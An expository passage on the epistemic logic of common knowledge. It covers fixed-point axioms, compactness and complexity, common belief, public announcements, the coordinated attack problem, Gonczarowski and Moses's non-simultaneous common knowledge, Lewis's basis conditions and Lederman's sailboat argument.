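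C(φ → E φ) → (φ → C φ).

Adding the fixed-point axiom and the induction rule to K, T, S4 or S5 gives a complete system for the corresponding models. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* calls this somewhat surprising, since the definition of C involves infinitely many levels but the two principles are finite.

### No finite number of levels is enough

However large k is, E^k φ does not always imply C φ. The counterexample has worlds 0, 1, 2, 3, … in a row and two agents, a and b. Agent a cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Agent b cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. The statement p is false at 0 and true everywhere else.

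At world 4, a chain of three links gets no further than world 1, so E³p is true, but a chain of four links gets to world 0, so E⁴p is false. In general, E^k p is true at world n exactly when n is greater than k. So for every k, E^k p holds at world k + 1, but C p fails there. The muddy children are in the same position before anybody speaks. With ten muddy foreheads, they have nine levels of mutual knowledge that somebody is muddy, but not the tenth.

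We can now put the notions of group knowledge in order. For any agent i in the group,

C φ → … → E³φ → E²φ → E φ → K_i φ → D φ → φ.

None of these arrows can be reversed:

| Stronger notion | Weaker notion | Case where only the weaker one holds |
|---|---|---|
| C φ, or E^(k+1) φ | E^k φ | p at world k + 1 in the row |
| E φ | K_i φ | p for Ann at 11 |
| K_i φ | D φ | q at 11 |
| D φ | φ | q at 01 |

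Halpern and Moses, who set out this hierarchy, also describe when its levels coincide. If several processors share one memory, and what they know depends only on its contents, whatever is distributed knowledge is also common knowledge. When each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network, all the levels are different.

When a group gains members, its distributed knowledge can only grow or stay the same, but its common knowledge can only shrink or stay the same, because a new member can only add links to the chains that define C.

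### What the infinite definition costs

A logic is compact if a set of formulas can be true together whenever each finite part of it can. Epistemic logic loses this property when we add C. The infinite set of formulas E p, E²p, E³p, … together with ¬C p is a counterexample. If the highest level in a finite part of this set is k, every formula in that part is true at world k + 1 in the row. But the whole set cannot be true at any world of any model, because C p is true wherever all the E^k p are. The argument that members lose nothing by sharing one formula each instead of infinitely many depended on compactness, so it does not carry over to a language with C.

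The failure also limits what we can prove. C p follows from E p, E²p, E³p, … taken together, but not from any finite number of them. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can use only finitely many premises. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) concludes that no system with finite proofs can be strongly complete, meaning able to derive everything that follows from any set of premises, including infinite sets. Such a system can at most be weakly complete, meaning able to prove every valid formula. Of the sixteen related systems in *Epistemic Logic over Similarity Graphs* (2023), the eight without common knowledge are strongly complete and the eight with it are only weakly complete.

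Even weak completeness can't be proved in the usual way, which is to build one model whose worlds are all the maximal consistent sets of formulas. The set containing ¬C p and every E^k p is consistent, because deriving a contradiction would use only finitely many of its members. It would therefore be part of some world in that model, but no world can make all its formulas true. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* instead builds a separate finite model for each formula, using only the formula's own parts. A formula of length n that is true in some model is true in one with at most 2^n worlds, so a computer can in principle decide whether any given formula is valid. If we add "for all" and "there exists" to the language, no program can even list all the valid formulas with common knowledge, and no axiom system can be even weakly complete.

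*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* gives the computational cost of deciding whether a formula is true at some world of some model:

| Logic | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| S4, one agent | PSPACE-complete | no change |
| S5, one agent | NP-complete | no change |
| S4 or S5, two or more agents | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. For a single S4 or S5 agent, C is the same as K_i, so it adds nothing. With two or more agents, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem once C is added, since some problems in EXPTIME have no such algorithm. These results describe the worst case of a search through all possible models.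 Checking whether C φ is true at a world in one given finite model is easy, because we only need to follow the links from that world and check φ at every world we reach.

### Where the definitions come apart

Barwise thought the agreement between the definitions was an artefact of possible-worlds models. In *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988), he distinguishes iterated knowledge, the fixed point and a "shared environment", and argues that no two are equivalent.

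Whether iterated knowledge and the fixed point differ depends on whether an agent who knows each of infinitely many statements also knows that they are all true. In a possible-worlds model the agent does, because every one of the statements is true at every world the agent considers possible. So if E φ, E²φ, E³φ, … all hold, then everyone knows each of φ, E φ, E²φ, …, and therefore everyone knows the whole infinite conjunction. Iterated knowledge is then a solution of the fixed-point equation.

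We can drop the assumption by adding a world, ∞, to the row 0, 1, 2, …. Let p be true at ∞. What a and b know at the numbered worlds stays the same. At ∞, each of them knows an event exactly when it contains ∞ and all but finitely many of the numbered worlds. They can still combine any finite number of things they know, but no accessibility relation describes their knowledge at ∞.

E^k p is false only at worlds 0 to k, so both agents know it at ∞, whatever k is. Iterated knowledge of p therefore holds at ∞, and only there, because E^n p is false at each numbered world n. The event "E^k p is true for every k" leaves out infinitely many worlds, so neither agent knows it, even at ∞, where both have every finite level of knowledge. Any solution X of the fixed-point equation must lie inside this event, so neither agent knows p ∧ X at ∞. The only solution is the impossible proposition, so p is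 not common knowledge in the fixed-point sense at any world.

If agents cannot combine infinitely many pieces of knowledge, the fixed point is the stronger notion. It implies every finite level, and also the levels after them, such as "everyone knows that E^k p is true for every k". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no collection of these further levels, however long, implies the fixed point. Several authors after Barwise proved the two definitions equivalent, which is consistent with this result because the proofs given in the encyclopedia assume that agents do know infinite conjunctions. Anyone who finds this assumption implausible for people or machines has a reason to prefer the fixed point as the definition.

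The shared-environment view starts from a situation, such as the scene at the guest's table, instead of a proposition. *Common Knowledge: Relating Anti-Founded Situation Semantics to Modal Logic Neighbourhood Semantics* describes φ as common knowledge in a situation if everyone in it knows both φ and the situation itself. The situation is therefore one of its own constituents. Standard set theory rules out sets that contain themselves, so Barwise modelled such situations in a set theory that permits them. Unlike the fixed-point equation, the view requires a particular situation that everybody knows about. This difference disappears in possible-worlds models, because Aumann's event F can serve as the situation, and such an event always exists when φ is common knowledge.

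### Common belief

Lewis's analysis was about reasons for belief. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what is common knowledge in his sense need not be knowledge, or even true. For belief, logicians usually replace axiom T with the weaker axiom D (unrelated to the operator D), under which nobody believes both φ and ¬φ. This gives the logic KD45. We can still define C by reachability and call it common belief, but the actual world may not be reachable from itself, so a common belief can be false.

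Common belief also lacks axiom 5. Suppose Carol believes that the lamp is on and that this is common belief, while Dan believes that the lamp is off and that its being off is common belief. Then it is not common belief that the lamp is on, because Dan believes it is off. But this lack of common belief is not itself common belief, because Carol believes that everyone shares her view. So ¬C φ can be true while C ¬C φ is false, even though Carol and Dan each have perfect insight into their own beliefs.

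Axioms D and 4 survive, which suggests that the logic of common belief is simply KD4. Ågotnes shows that it is stronger than this. One additional principle, which Ågotnes traces to Giacomo Bonanno, is

C(C φ → φ).

A group commonly believes that its common beliefs are true. This follows from axiom 5 for individuals, which gives every world that somebody considers possible a link to itself. The actual world may lack such a link, so a common belief can be false, but the group cannot commonly believe that its common beliefs might be wrong.

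Andreas Herzig conjectured that adding this principle to KD4 would give the complete logic of common belief, and thought the question the most important open problem in the field. Ågotnes's answer is that one more axiom is needed and that it depends on the number of agents. Let Ĉφ stand for ¬C¬φ, which means that φ is true at some reachable world. For two agents the axiom is

(Ĉφ₁ ∧ Ĉφ₂ ∧ Ĉφ₃) → Ĉ((Ĉφ₁ ∧ Ĉφ₂) ∨ (Ĉφ₁ ∧ Ĉφ₃) ∨ (Ĉφ₂ ∧ Ĉφ₃)).

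Suppose three chains lead from the actual world to worlds where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are true. With only two agents, at least two of the chains must begin with a link for the same agent. By axiom 5, the worlds this agent considers possible are all linked to each other. So from the world that one of those first links leads to, we can reach the ends of both chains.

The axiom fails with three agents. If Carol is certain that a car is red, Dan that it is green and Eve that it is blue, and each thinks everyone agrees, then we can reach a red, a green and a blue world from the actual world, but we can't reach any of these three from another. For n agents, the corresponding axiom concerns n + 1 formulas, and Ågotnes proves that KD4 with the two additional axioms is complete for every n ≥ 2. Herzig's conjecture is right if we don't fix the number of agents, since the logic then no longer includes the counting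 axiom.

Introspection fails in another way when we consider knowledge and belief together. An agent with perfect introspection knows what they believe, but Bonanno and Nehring (2000) point out that a group may lack common knowledge of what it commonly believes. Whether φ is common belief depends on what the other members believe, and Carol can be right about Dan's beliefs without knowing that she is.

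## When does communication turn distributed knowledge into common knowledge?

At 11, q is distributed knowledge between Ann and Bob, but neither of them knows it. Suppose they talk aloud, each certain that the other hears and believes every word. Ann says that p is true. This eliminates 01 and 00, where p is false, and leaves two worlds:

| World | Worlds Ann considers possible | Worlds Bob considers possible |
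|---|---|---|
| 11 (actual) | 11, 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 11, 10 | 10 |

Bob now knows q, because 11 is the only world he considers possible. Ann still can't exclude 10, so she doesn't know q. Bob then says that p → q, which eliminates 10. Only 11 remains, so q is true at every world that Ann and Bob can reach and is therefore common knowledge. If Bob speaks first, q still becomes common knowledge, but Ann knows it before Bob does.

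### Public announcements

Logicians define a public announcement by this deletion of worlds. The formula [ψ]φ means "after a public announcement of ψ, φ is true", and its truth condition is:

[ψ]φ is true at w if and only if ψ is false at w, or φ is true at w after we delete every world where ψ is false.

The first alternative is included because nobody can truthfully announce something false. The links between the remaining worlds do not change. At world 11, [p]K_B q, [p]¬K_A q and [p][p → q]C q are all true.

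If ψ is not about knowledge, deleting the worlds where ψ is false does not affect its truth at the worlds that remain. ψ is then true throughout the new model, including at every reachable world, so it is common knowledge. A statement about knowledge, however, can become false when it is announced. After Ann has announced p, suppose Bob says "q is true and you don't know it", or q ∧ ¬K_A q, instead of p → q. His statement is true at 11 and false at 10, so it eliminates 10 and makes q common knowledge. But Ann now knows q, so the statement has become false. Logicians call it a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore.

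### Sharing within a group

People can also share information privately. Suppose a third person, Grace, can't tell any of the four worlds apart. If Ann and Bob make their announcements in front of her, she learns q too. If they go into another room to talk, she learns only that they have talked.

Ågotnes and Wáng study this second kind of event with an operator R_G, where R_G φ means that φ is true after the members of G have shared all their information. They call this "resolving" the group's distributed knowledge. To evaluate R_G φ, we give every member of G the intersection of the members' accessibility relations, leave everyone else's relation unchanged, and check φ in the resulting model. This removes links but keeps all the worlds. Grace still considers all four worlds possible, but she knows that Ann and Bob now have the same information. For example, she knows that Ann knows q if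 and only if Bob does.

After the members have shared, they all have the same relation. It is an equivalence relation, so a chain of links never leads anywhere that a single link doesn't. Whatever one member knows is therefore common knowledge in the group. This gives Ågotnes and Wáng an exact condition for φ to become common knowledge:

R_G C_G φ ↔ D_G R_G φ.

A group can make φ common knowledge by sharing if and only if it already has distributed knowledge that φ will be true afterwards. The condition is not simply D_G φ because sharing can change whether φ is true. We can work out the effect with a few further principles:

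| Principle | In words |
|---|---|
| R_G p ↔ p, for a basic statement p | Sharing does not change basic facts. |
| R_G ¬φ ↔ ¬R_G φ | ¬φ is true afterwards exactly when φ is not. |
| R_G(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (R_G φ ∧ R_G ψ) | A conjunction is true afterwards exactly when both parts are. |
| R_G K_i φ ↔ D_G R_G φ, for i in G | A member knows φ afterwards exactly when the group had distributed knowledge that φ would be true. |
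| R_G K_i φ ↔ K_i R_G φ, for i outside G | An outsider knows φ afterwards exactly when the outsider already knew that φ would be true. |

For a basic fact such as q, R q is equivalent to q, so distributed knowledge is enough. It is not enough for q ∧ ¬K_A q, which is distributed knowledge at 11 but which Ann, as we saw, can never know. The principles show that sharing cannot make it common knowledge:

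1. R K_A q ↔ D q follows from the fourth principle and the first.
2. R(q ∧ ¬K_A q) ↔ (q ∧ ¬D q) follows from line 1 and the first three principles.
3. R C(q ∧ ¬K_A q) ↔ D(q ∧ ¬D q) follows from line 2 and the condition for common knowledge.
4. D(q ∧ ¬D q) is contradictory, because it implies both D q and ¬D q.

A formula can also become common knowledge without having been distributed knowledge. Before Ann and Bob share, q ∧ K_A q is false at 11, so it cannot be distributed knowledge there, but it is common knowledge after they share.

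If a formula contains R but not C, we can use such principles to rewrite it without R. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (2026) explains that this is how one proves the axioms for R complete, by reducing them to the known axioms for D. When C is present, this method fails for groups that partly overlap, for instance if Ann and Bob share what they know and we ask what is then common knowledge between Bob and Grace. Ågotnes and Wáng add an induction rule for such cases and prove that the enlarged system is complete.

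Sharing in this sense can achieve more than any conversation. Every formula that Carol and Dan know is true at all four worlds of the lamp model, so announcing these formulas would eliminate no worlds. Yet after resolution, they have common knowledge that the lamp is on. Ågotnes and Wáng assume that if one member can tell two worlds apart, the others can somehow learn to do so.

### The coordinated attack problem

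Public announcement and resolution both assume that the information reaches everybody, and at the same moment. The coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978, shows what happens when a message might not arrive. Two divisions of an army are on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals, A and B, can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too, and neither will attack if no message gets through.

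General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When this arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B doesn't know that A knows this. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but its sender is left unsure whether it arrived.

We can prove by induction that no number of deliveries is enough:

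1. With no deliveries, there is no attack.
2. Suppose that k deliveries are not enough, but that k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had been lost.
3. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general would attack in that case too. Then k deliveries are enough after all, which contradicts the assumption.

Halpern and Moses explain this result in terms of common knowledge. They add time to the possible-worlds model by making each world a moment in a possible history. An agent considers possible every moment at which they would have seen and done the same things so far. The generals follow fixed rules, so each general's actions depend only on what they have seen and on their clock. Let ψ be the statement that both are attacking. If A attacks, A also attacks at every moment that A considers possible.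 Under a correct plan, B attacks at those moments too, so A knows ψ. The same argument applies to B, so ψ → E ψ is true at every moment in every history, and the induction rule gives ψ → C ψ. The generals can therefore attack only if it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

Unreliable messages can't create common knowledge. Suppose B received the last message to arrive. A has seen exactly what A would have seen if that message had been lost. Since C φ is true if and only if A knows that it is, C φ has the same truth value in both cases. We can remove the remaining messages one at a time in the same way. So φ is common knowledge after any number of deliveries only if it would also have been common knowledge at that time with no deliveries. An attack does not meet this condition, but some facts do. Halpern and Moses note that if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock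 it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows that the generals would fail to reach common knowledge even if its definition didn't require infinitely many levels. If each agent can be in only finitely many states, as is true of any real computer, then C φ is equivalent to E^k φ for some large enough k. The impossibility result still holds for such systems, so generals with finitely many states can't reach even that finite level.

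Letting the generals attack at different times does not help either. Halpern and Moses prove that no plan can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. But the generals can have a plan under which, if one attacks, the other very probably will too, provided that each messenger has a known chance of getting through.

### Why common knowledge has to begin for everyone at once

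Even reliable messages can fail to create common knowledge. Suppose Ann sends Bob a message that doesn't mention the time, and both know that it will arrive either immediately or after exactly one second. This example is from Halpern and Moses, who call the agents R2 and D2.

Ann's message takes at most one second to reach Bob, so one second after sending it, she knows that he has it. Bob can't tell how long it took. If it arrived immediately, Ann needs another second to be sure that he has it, so he has to wait one second after receiving it to know that she is sure. But the message may have taken the full second, so Ann has to wait until two seconds after sending it to know that Bob knows she is sure. Each further repetition of "Ann knows that Bob knows" takes another second. If the maximum delay were a nanosecond instead, they would reach a billion repetitions within a second, but the message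 would still never be common knowledge.

The delay itself does not prevent common knowledge. If both knew that the message took exactly one second, its contents would be common knowledge one second after Ann sent it. An uncertain delay does not prevent it either if they share a clock and Ann writes the time on the message. If she sends it at noon, they both know that it will have arrived by one second past noon, and its contents become common knowledge at that moment.

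In both of these cases, the two agents' information changes at the same moment. This simultaneous change is necessary because C φ is equivalent to K_i C φ for every member i of the group. The fixed-point axiom gives one direction of the equivalence and axiom T the other. So nobody knows that φ is common knowledge until it is, and then everybody knows at once. Fagin and colleagues also prove the converse, that if several agents' actions always occur simultaneously, then whenever the actions occur, it is common knowledge that they are occurring.

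Real clocks and messages are never perfectly predictable. Halpern and Moses prove that in any system with this kind of imprecision, nothing can become common knowledge that was not common knowledge from the start. This seems to conflict with their argument that agreements and coordinated actions require common knowledge, since people and computers manage both every day. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) call this the Halpern–Moses paradox. They point out that, by this result, small variations in internet delays would prevent any new idea raised in a video meeting from being common knowledge when the meeting ends.

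### Coarser time and weaker kinds of common knowledge

Fagin and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that the result depends on how finely we divide time. If we model the meeting minute by minute, delays of a few milliseconds disappear, and what people say does become common knowledge. To decide whether this simplification is legitimate, they write down the behaviour we care about and check whether the detailed model produces it too. If the muddy children need between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what they hear, they still answer every question correctly, so the simple model is good enough. It would not be good enough if the children had to answer at exactly the same instant.

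Agents can also act as if they had common knowledge. Halpern and Moses consider an "eager" policy under which Ann treats her message as common knowledge as soon as she sends it and Bob does so as soon as he receives it. Ann may be wrong for up to a second, because Bob may not have the message yet. They compare this to a database whose copies at different sites may briefly disagree while each site records a new transaction. The disagreement is harmless unless somebody relies on the copies agreeing during that interval.

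Gonczarowski and Moses object that it is unclear how widely such an "as if" applies, and cite economic models in which small uncertainties about timing have surprising consequences. The test that Fagin and colleagues propose should catch these cases, but it requires us to analyse the detailed model, which the simplification was supposed to let us avoid.

The second reply is that most tasks don't need perfect simultaneity, so they don't need full common knowledge either. We can define weaker kinds by keeping the fixed-point equation X ↔ E(φ ∧ X) and relaxing its "everyone knows". Halpern and Moses introduced three:

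| Kind of common knowledge | What replaces "everyone knows φ" | Communication that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common | Each agent knows φ at some moment within a single interval of length ε that includes the present. | A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε of each other |
| Timestamped | Each agent knows φ when their own clock reads T. | Messages with a known maximum delay, and clocks that differ by at most a known amount |
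| Eventual | Each agent knows φ at some time, past, present or future. | Messages that are certain to arrive, however late |

If messages always arrive within ε, General A can send the order and attack immediately, and General B can attack on receiving it. The attacks are then at most ε apart, and coordinating this closely requires ε-common knowledge. If messages are certain to arrive but may take any length of time, the generals can have eventual common knowledge but can't use messages to gain ε-common knowledge, whatever ε is. Timestamped common knowledge is the same as ordinary common knowledge when all the clocks agree, and implies ε-common knowledge when the clocks differ by at most ε.

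ε-common knowledge and eventual common knowledge lack some properties of common knowledge. If φ changes from true to false during an interval, everyone may know φ at one moment and ¬φ at another, so ε-common knowledge of φ does not imply that φ is true now. For eventual common knowledge, the fixed-point definition is not equivalent to eventually reaching every finite level of knowledge, even for facts that never change. Suppose that General A favours an attack, and that the generals acknowledge each other's messages for ever and every messenger happens to get through. Each finite level of knowledge about A's preference is eventually reached, but because the messengers might have failed, the preference never becomes eventual common knowledge in the fixed-point sense.

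### Common knowledge without simultaneity

Gonczarowski and Moses think the definition of common knowledge should change. The usual definition concerns what Ann and Bob know about each other's knowledge at the same moment. Theirs concerns what Ann knows, when she sends a message, about what Bob knows when he receives it, what Bob knows then about what Ann knew when she sent it, and so on.

To make this precise, choose an event e_i for each agent i, such as sending or receiving a certain message. The agent must always be aware of the event while it is happening. Then define:

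- K_i@e φ is true in a history if e_i happens at some time in it and i knows φ whenever e_i happens.
- E_@ φ is true if K_i@e φ is true for every i in the group.
- C_@ φ is true if E_@ φ, E_@ E_@ φ, E_@ E_@ E_@ φ and so on are all true.

If nothing changes over time, C_@ is equivalent to ordinary common knowledge. It also has its own induction rule: if φ implies E_@ φ in every history, then φ implies C_@ φ.

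The induction rule applies to Ann's message with the uncertain delay. Let φ be the statement that Ann sends this message at some time. When she sends it, she knows φ. The message is certain to arrive, and when it does, Bob knows φ too. So φ implies E_@ φ, and by the rule it implies C_@ φ. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the delay. Gonczarowski and Moses give the example of a note sent by carrier pigeon, which takes between seven and eight hours to arrive. If pigeons always arrive, the contents of the note are common knowledge between the sender as the pigeon leaves and the recipient as it lands.

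Gonczarowski and Moses call events "co-occurring" if, in every possible history, either all of them happen, though not necessarily at the same time, or none does. They prove that sending and receiving a message always makes its contents common knowledge, in their sense, if and only if the sending and receiving co-occur.

Their version of the coordinated attack problem shows why the new definition matters. Two generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are favourable, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns whether conditions are favourable and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Under the usual definition, they can't have common knowledge of the conditions before sundown, so if they waited for it, they would never prepare in time. But the first general can safely start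 preparing when the emissary leaves, and the second when the news arrives. Under the new definition, the news is common knowledge between these two events.

We could find the plan in this example without any theory, so Gonczarowski and Moses prove a general result about a family of such games, in which players may learn and communicate in many ways and a failed attack is infinitely costly. The players can expect to gain from playing if and only if they can have common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are favourable and that both events happen early enough. In one of the games, the first player's deadline is period 49 but messages take at least 50 periods, so the first player has to attack before the second has heard anything, and can still do so safely.

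A drawback of the new definition is that C_@ φ describes a whole history, so φ need not be true at every moment of it. Suppose Ann writes on a rainy Monday and Bob reads her letter on a sunny Tuesday. At those two events, it can be common knowledge between them that Ann is certain it is raining "today" and Bob is certain it is not. Under the usual definition, a theorem of Aumann's rules out such disagreement between people who started with the same probabilities. Under the new one, Gonczarowski and Moses recover the theorem only for statements whose truth doesn't change over time.

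Gonczarowski and Moses present their definition as a resolution of the paradox. It explains why so much coordination succeeds without simultaneity, but tasks that require simultaneous action still require the old kind of common knowledge. Choosing "i's clock reads T" as each agent's event essentially gives timestamped common knowledge, but the new definition allows any event, so the agents don't need clocks. It doesn't help generals with unreliable messengers, since one general may send a message that the other never receives. Gonczarowski and Moses do not count this as a defect, because the benefits of common knowledge are also missing in that situation.

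Under the new definition, q can become common knowledge even if Ann and Bob don't hear each other instantly. Suppose they write letters that are certain to arrive, though neither knows how long they take. Ann writes that p is true. Bob already knows that p → q, so he learns q when he reads her letter, and he replies that p → q is true. Bob's sending the reply and Ann's receiving it are co-occurring events, and the two letters together imply q. The new definition therefore makes q common knowledge between Bob as he posts his reply and Ann as she opens it, whereas under the usual definition q may never become common knowledge, however many letters follow.

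## When does a public event give a group common knowledge?

Common knowledge often seems to arise without any exchange of messages. If a goat walks into a crowded room, the people there immediately seem to have common knowledge that there is a goat in the room. *Reasoning with reasons* (Vromen 2023) takes this example from Robert Stalnaker. The logic of public announcements doesn't explain it, because it assumes that an announcement removes the same worlds for everyone. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) offers an explanation by listing conditions that a situation has to meet.

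### Lewis's basis for common knowledge

Lewis calls a state of affairs A a basis for common knowledge of φ in a group if A holds and meets three conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Access | Everyone has reason to believe that A holds. |
| Visibility | A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds. |
| Content | A indicates φ to everyone. |

In the earlier class example, A is the fact that a student has said aloud that the instructor will be late, and φ is the statement that the instructor will be late. All three conditions hold, because everyone heard the student, everyone could see that the others were listening, and the student's word is evidence for φ.

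An event may not be publicly visible even if everyone in a group sees it. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, describe an apartment building whose residents look through cracks in their drapes and see an act of vandalism in the courtyard. Each resident has reason to believe that the vandalism happened, but what they see gives them no reason to believe that their neighbours saw it too.

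"A indicates φ to i" means that a reason for i to believe that A holds would itself give i a reason to believe φ. Lewis marks this link with the word "thereby". Everyone in the class has reason to believe that Paris is in France, so it is true of each of them that if they have reason to believe that the student spoke, they have reason to believe that Paris is in France. But the announcement does not indicate that Paris is in France, because it is not what gives them reason to believe it. Vromen uses this kind of case to show that indication has to be stronger than an ordinary "if … then".

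### The first three levels

Lewis argued informally that a basis gives everyone reason to believe φ, reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe φ, and so on without end. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, reconstructed the argument formally. Let RB_i φ stand for "agent i has reason to believe φ" and Ind_i φ for "A indicates φ to i". (A stays the same throughout, so we can leave it out of the notation.) In Vromen's presentation, the reconstruction uses these axioms, for all members i and j:

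| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Detachment (A1) | (Ind_i φ ∧ RB_i A) → RB_i φ | If A indicates φ to i, and i has reason to believe that A holds, then i has reason to believe φ. |
| Shared standards (C4) | Ind_i φ → RB_i Ind_j φ | If A indicates φ to i, then i has reason to believe that A indicates φ to j. |
| Transfer (A6) | (Ind_i RB_j A ∧ RB_i Ind_j φ) → Ind_i RB_j φ | If A indicates to i that j has reason to believe A, and i has reason to believe that A indicates φ to j, then A indicates to i that j has reason to believe φ. |

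The first three levels follow in eight lines:

1. Ind_i φ is the Content condition.
2. RB_i φ follows from line 1 and Access by Detachment.
3. RB_i Ind_j φ follows from line 1 by Shared standards.
4. Ind_i RB_j φ follows from line 3 and Visibility by Transfer.
5. RB_i RB_j φ follows from line 4 and Access by Detachment.
6. RB_i Ind_j RB_k φ follows from line 4, with k in place of j, by Shared standards.
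7. Ind_i RB_j RB_k φ follows from line 6 and Visibility by Transfer.
8. RB_i RB_j RB_k φ follows from line 7 and Access by Detachment.

Lines 2, 5 and 8 are the three levels, and each further level takes another three lines. Line 2 doesn't depend on people reasoning alike, but every later level does, because of lines 3 and 6 and every third line after them. Suppose Carol trusts the student who spoke but thinks that Dan takes the student for a practical joker. The announcement gives Carol a reason to believe that the instructor will be late, but no reason to believe that Dan has such a reason. Line 3 fails, so the argument stops at line 2, even though everyone in the room heard the announcement.

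Lewis went from line 1 to line 4 in one step. That step needs the principle (Ind_i RB_j A ∧ Ind_i φ) → Ind_i RB_j φ, which he supported by saying that people have reason to believe they share inductive standards and background information. Vromen points out that Lewis never derives this principle from his definitions. It does follow from Shared standards and Transfer. Shared standards only has to hold for φ and for statements about who has reason to believe φ, so Carol and Dan can disagree about everything else the announcement shows.

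Cubitt and Sugden explain "i has reason to believe φ" as meaning that φ is true in the logic of reasoning that i accepts as a standard. φ is then either self-evident in that logic, perhaps through observation, or derivable by i's deductive or inductive rules of inference. Vromen objects that these standards have to be consistent, so nobody could have reasons to believe two contradictory statements, although people often do. When Richard Nixon was president, his being a Quaker was a reason to believe that he was a pacifist, and his being a Republican was a reason to believe that he was not. Vromen therefore treats reasons as objects in a logic inspired by justification logic, where different terms can represent the two pieces of evidence about Nixon.

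### From reasons to beliefs

Lewis's conditions produce a chain of reasons to believe, and a person can have a reason to believe something without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these reasons as potential beliefs. Carol comes to believe that Dan has reason to believe that she has reason to believe φ only if she draws the inference, which she may well not do. The reasons can also mislead, since the instructor may turn up on time. Lewis's conditions therefore guarantee much less than the inheritance axiom t:φ → K_i φ, which gives every agent knowledge of φ.

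This modesty protects Lewis from a common objection to iterated knowledge, that finite minds have no room for infinitely many beliefs about beliefs. The objection may be weak anyway. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, replies that we know, for every number n above zero, that there are not exactly n unicorns, and we have this infinite amount of knowledge without effort. Sbardolini (2024), in *Who’s afraid of common knowledge?*, adds that under the fixed-point definition, people don't need to make the infinite series of checks that some critics think common knowledge would require.

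Paternotte (2011), in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, finds each existing account either too strong for people with limited minds or too weak to describe the state they are in. Paternotte's definition formalizes Lewis's account and is equivalent to probabilistic common belief. An agent p-believes φ if they give it a probability above p, and φ is common p-belief if everyone p-believes φ, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes φ, and so on.

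Confidence need not fall from one level to the next. Let F be the event that all the students heard the announcement, and suppose that whenever F occurs, each of them is more than 95% sure of F. Then "everyone is more than 95% sure of F" is true whenever F is, so each student gives it at least as high a probability as F. When F occurs, everyone is therefore more than 95% sure that everyone is more than 95% sure of F. The same reasoning gives every higher level. This is the induction rule with "is more than 95% sure" in place of "knows".

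### The sailboat argument

Lederman argues that even an event in full view of two perfect reasoners fails to produce common knowledge. In his example, Roman and Columba are contestants on a game show, and each has a button. They can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage. The hosts put a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast there, then replace it with another boat chosen at random. If the new mast is taller and both players press their buttons, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the new mast is not taller, pays $100. Today the new mast is 300 cm tall.

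The fact that the mast is taller than 100 cm is as public as any fact could be, in the ordinary sense of being out in the open. Lederman argues against the principle that if it is public among some people that they are ideal reasoners, then anything else public among them is common knowledge. The principle concerns only ideal reasoners, so a defender can't blame its failure on laziness or poor memory.

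Before the game, the hosts announce that both players are ideal reasoners and teach them some facts about eyesight. By the principle, the players then have common knowledge of these premises:

- **Closure:** Each player knows whatever follows logically from what they know, at least as far as this argument needs.
- **No known illusion:** If the mast looks r cm tall to a player, then for all that player knows, it is r cm tall.
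- **Interpersonal ignorance:** If the mast looks r cm tall to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 3% shorter (0.97r cm) to the other.

"For all Roman knows, φ" means that Roman does not know ¬φ, so φ is true in some world he considers possible. The figure of 3% is an estimate. Lederman supposes that people judge correctly which of two masts is taller about 80% of the time when the heights differ by 3%, which is roughly in line with experiments on similar tasks. The argument runs as follows:

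1. The mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. By interpersonal ignorance, for all Roman knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba.
2. Roman knows that if it looks 291 cm tall to Columba, then for all she knows, it looks 282.3 cm tall to him. By closure, someone who knows a conditional and can't rule out its "if" part can't rule out its "then" part either. So for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, it looks 282.3 cm tall to Roman.
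3. Each repetition takes off another 3%. After 36 steps the height is 100.2 cm, and after 37 it is 97.2 cm.
4. By no known illusion, one more level leads from a mast that looks 97.2 cm tall to a mast that is 97.2 cm tall.

So the players cannot have 38 levels of mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and therefore it is not common knowledge. The heights work like the row of worlds 0, 1, 2, …, where each link was short but a long enough chain reached the world where p was false. With a smaller margin of error, the chain is longer but still gets below 100 cm, after 110 steps if the margin is 1% and after 1,099 if it is 0.1%.

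Lederman's argument works even if the players know their own minds perfectly. He constructs a model in which each player knows exactly how the mast looks to them, and it is common knowledge that whoever knows something knows that they know it. The players lack only exact knowledge of each other's experience. Allowing perfect self-knowledge distinguishes the argument from Williamson's otherwise similar case against axiom 4.

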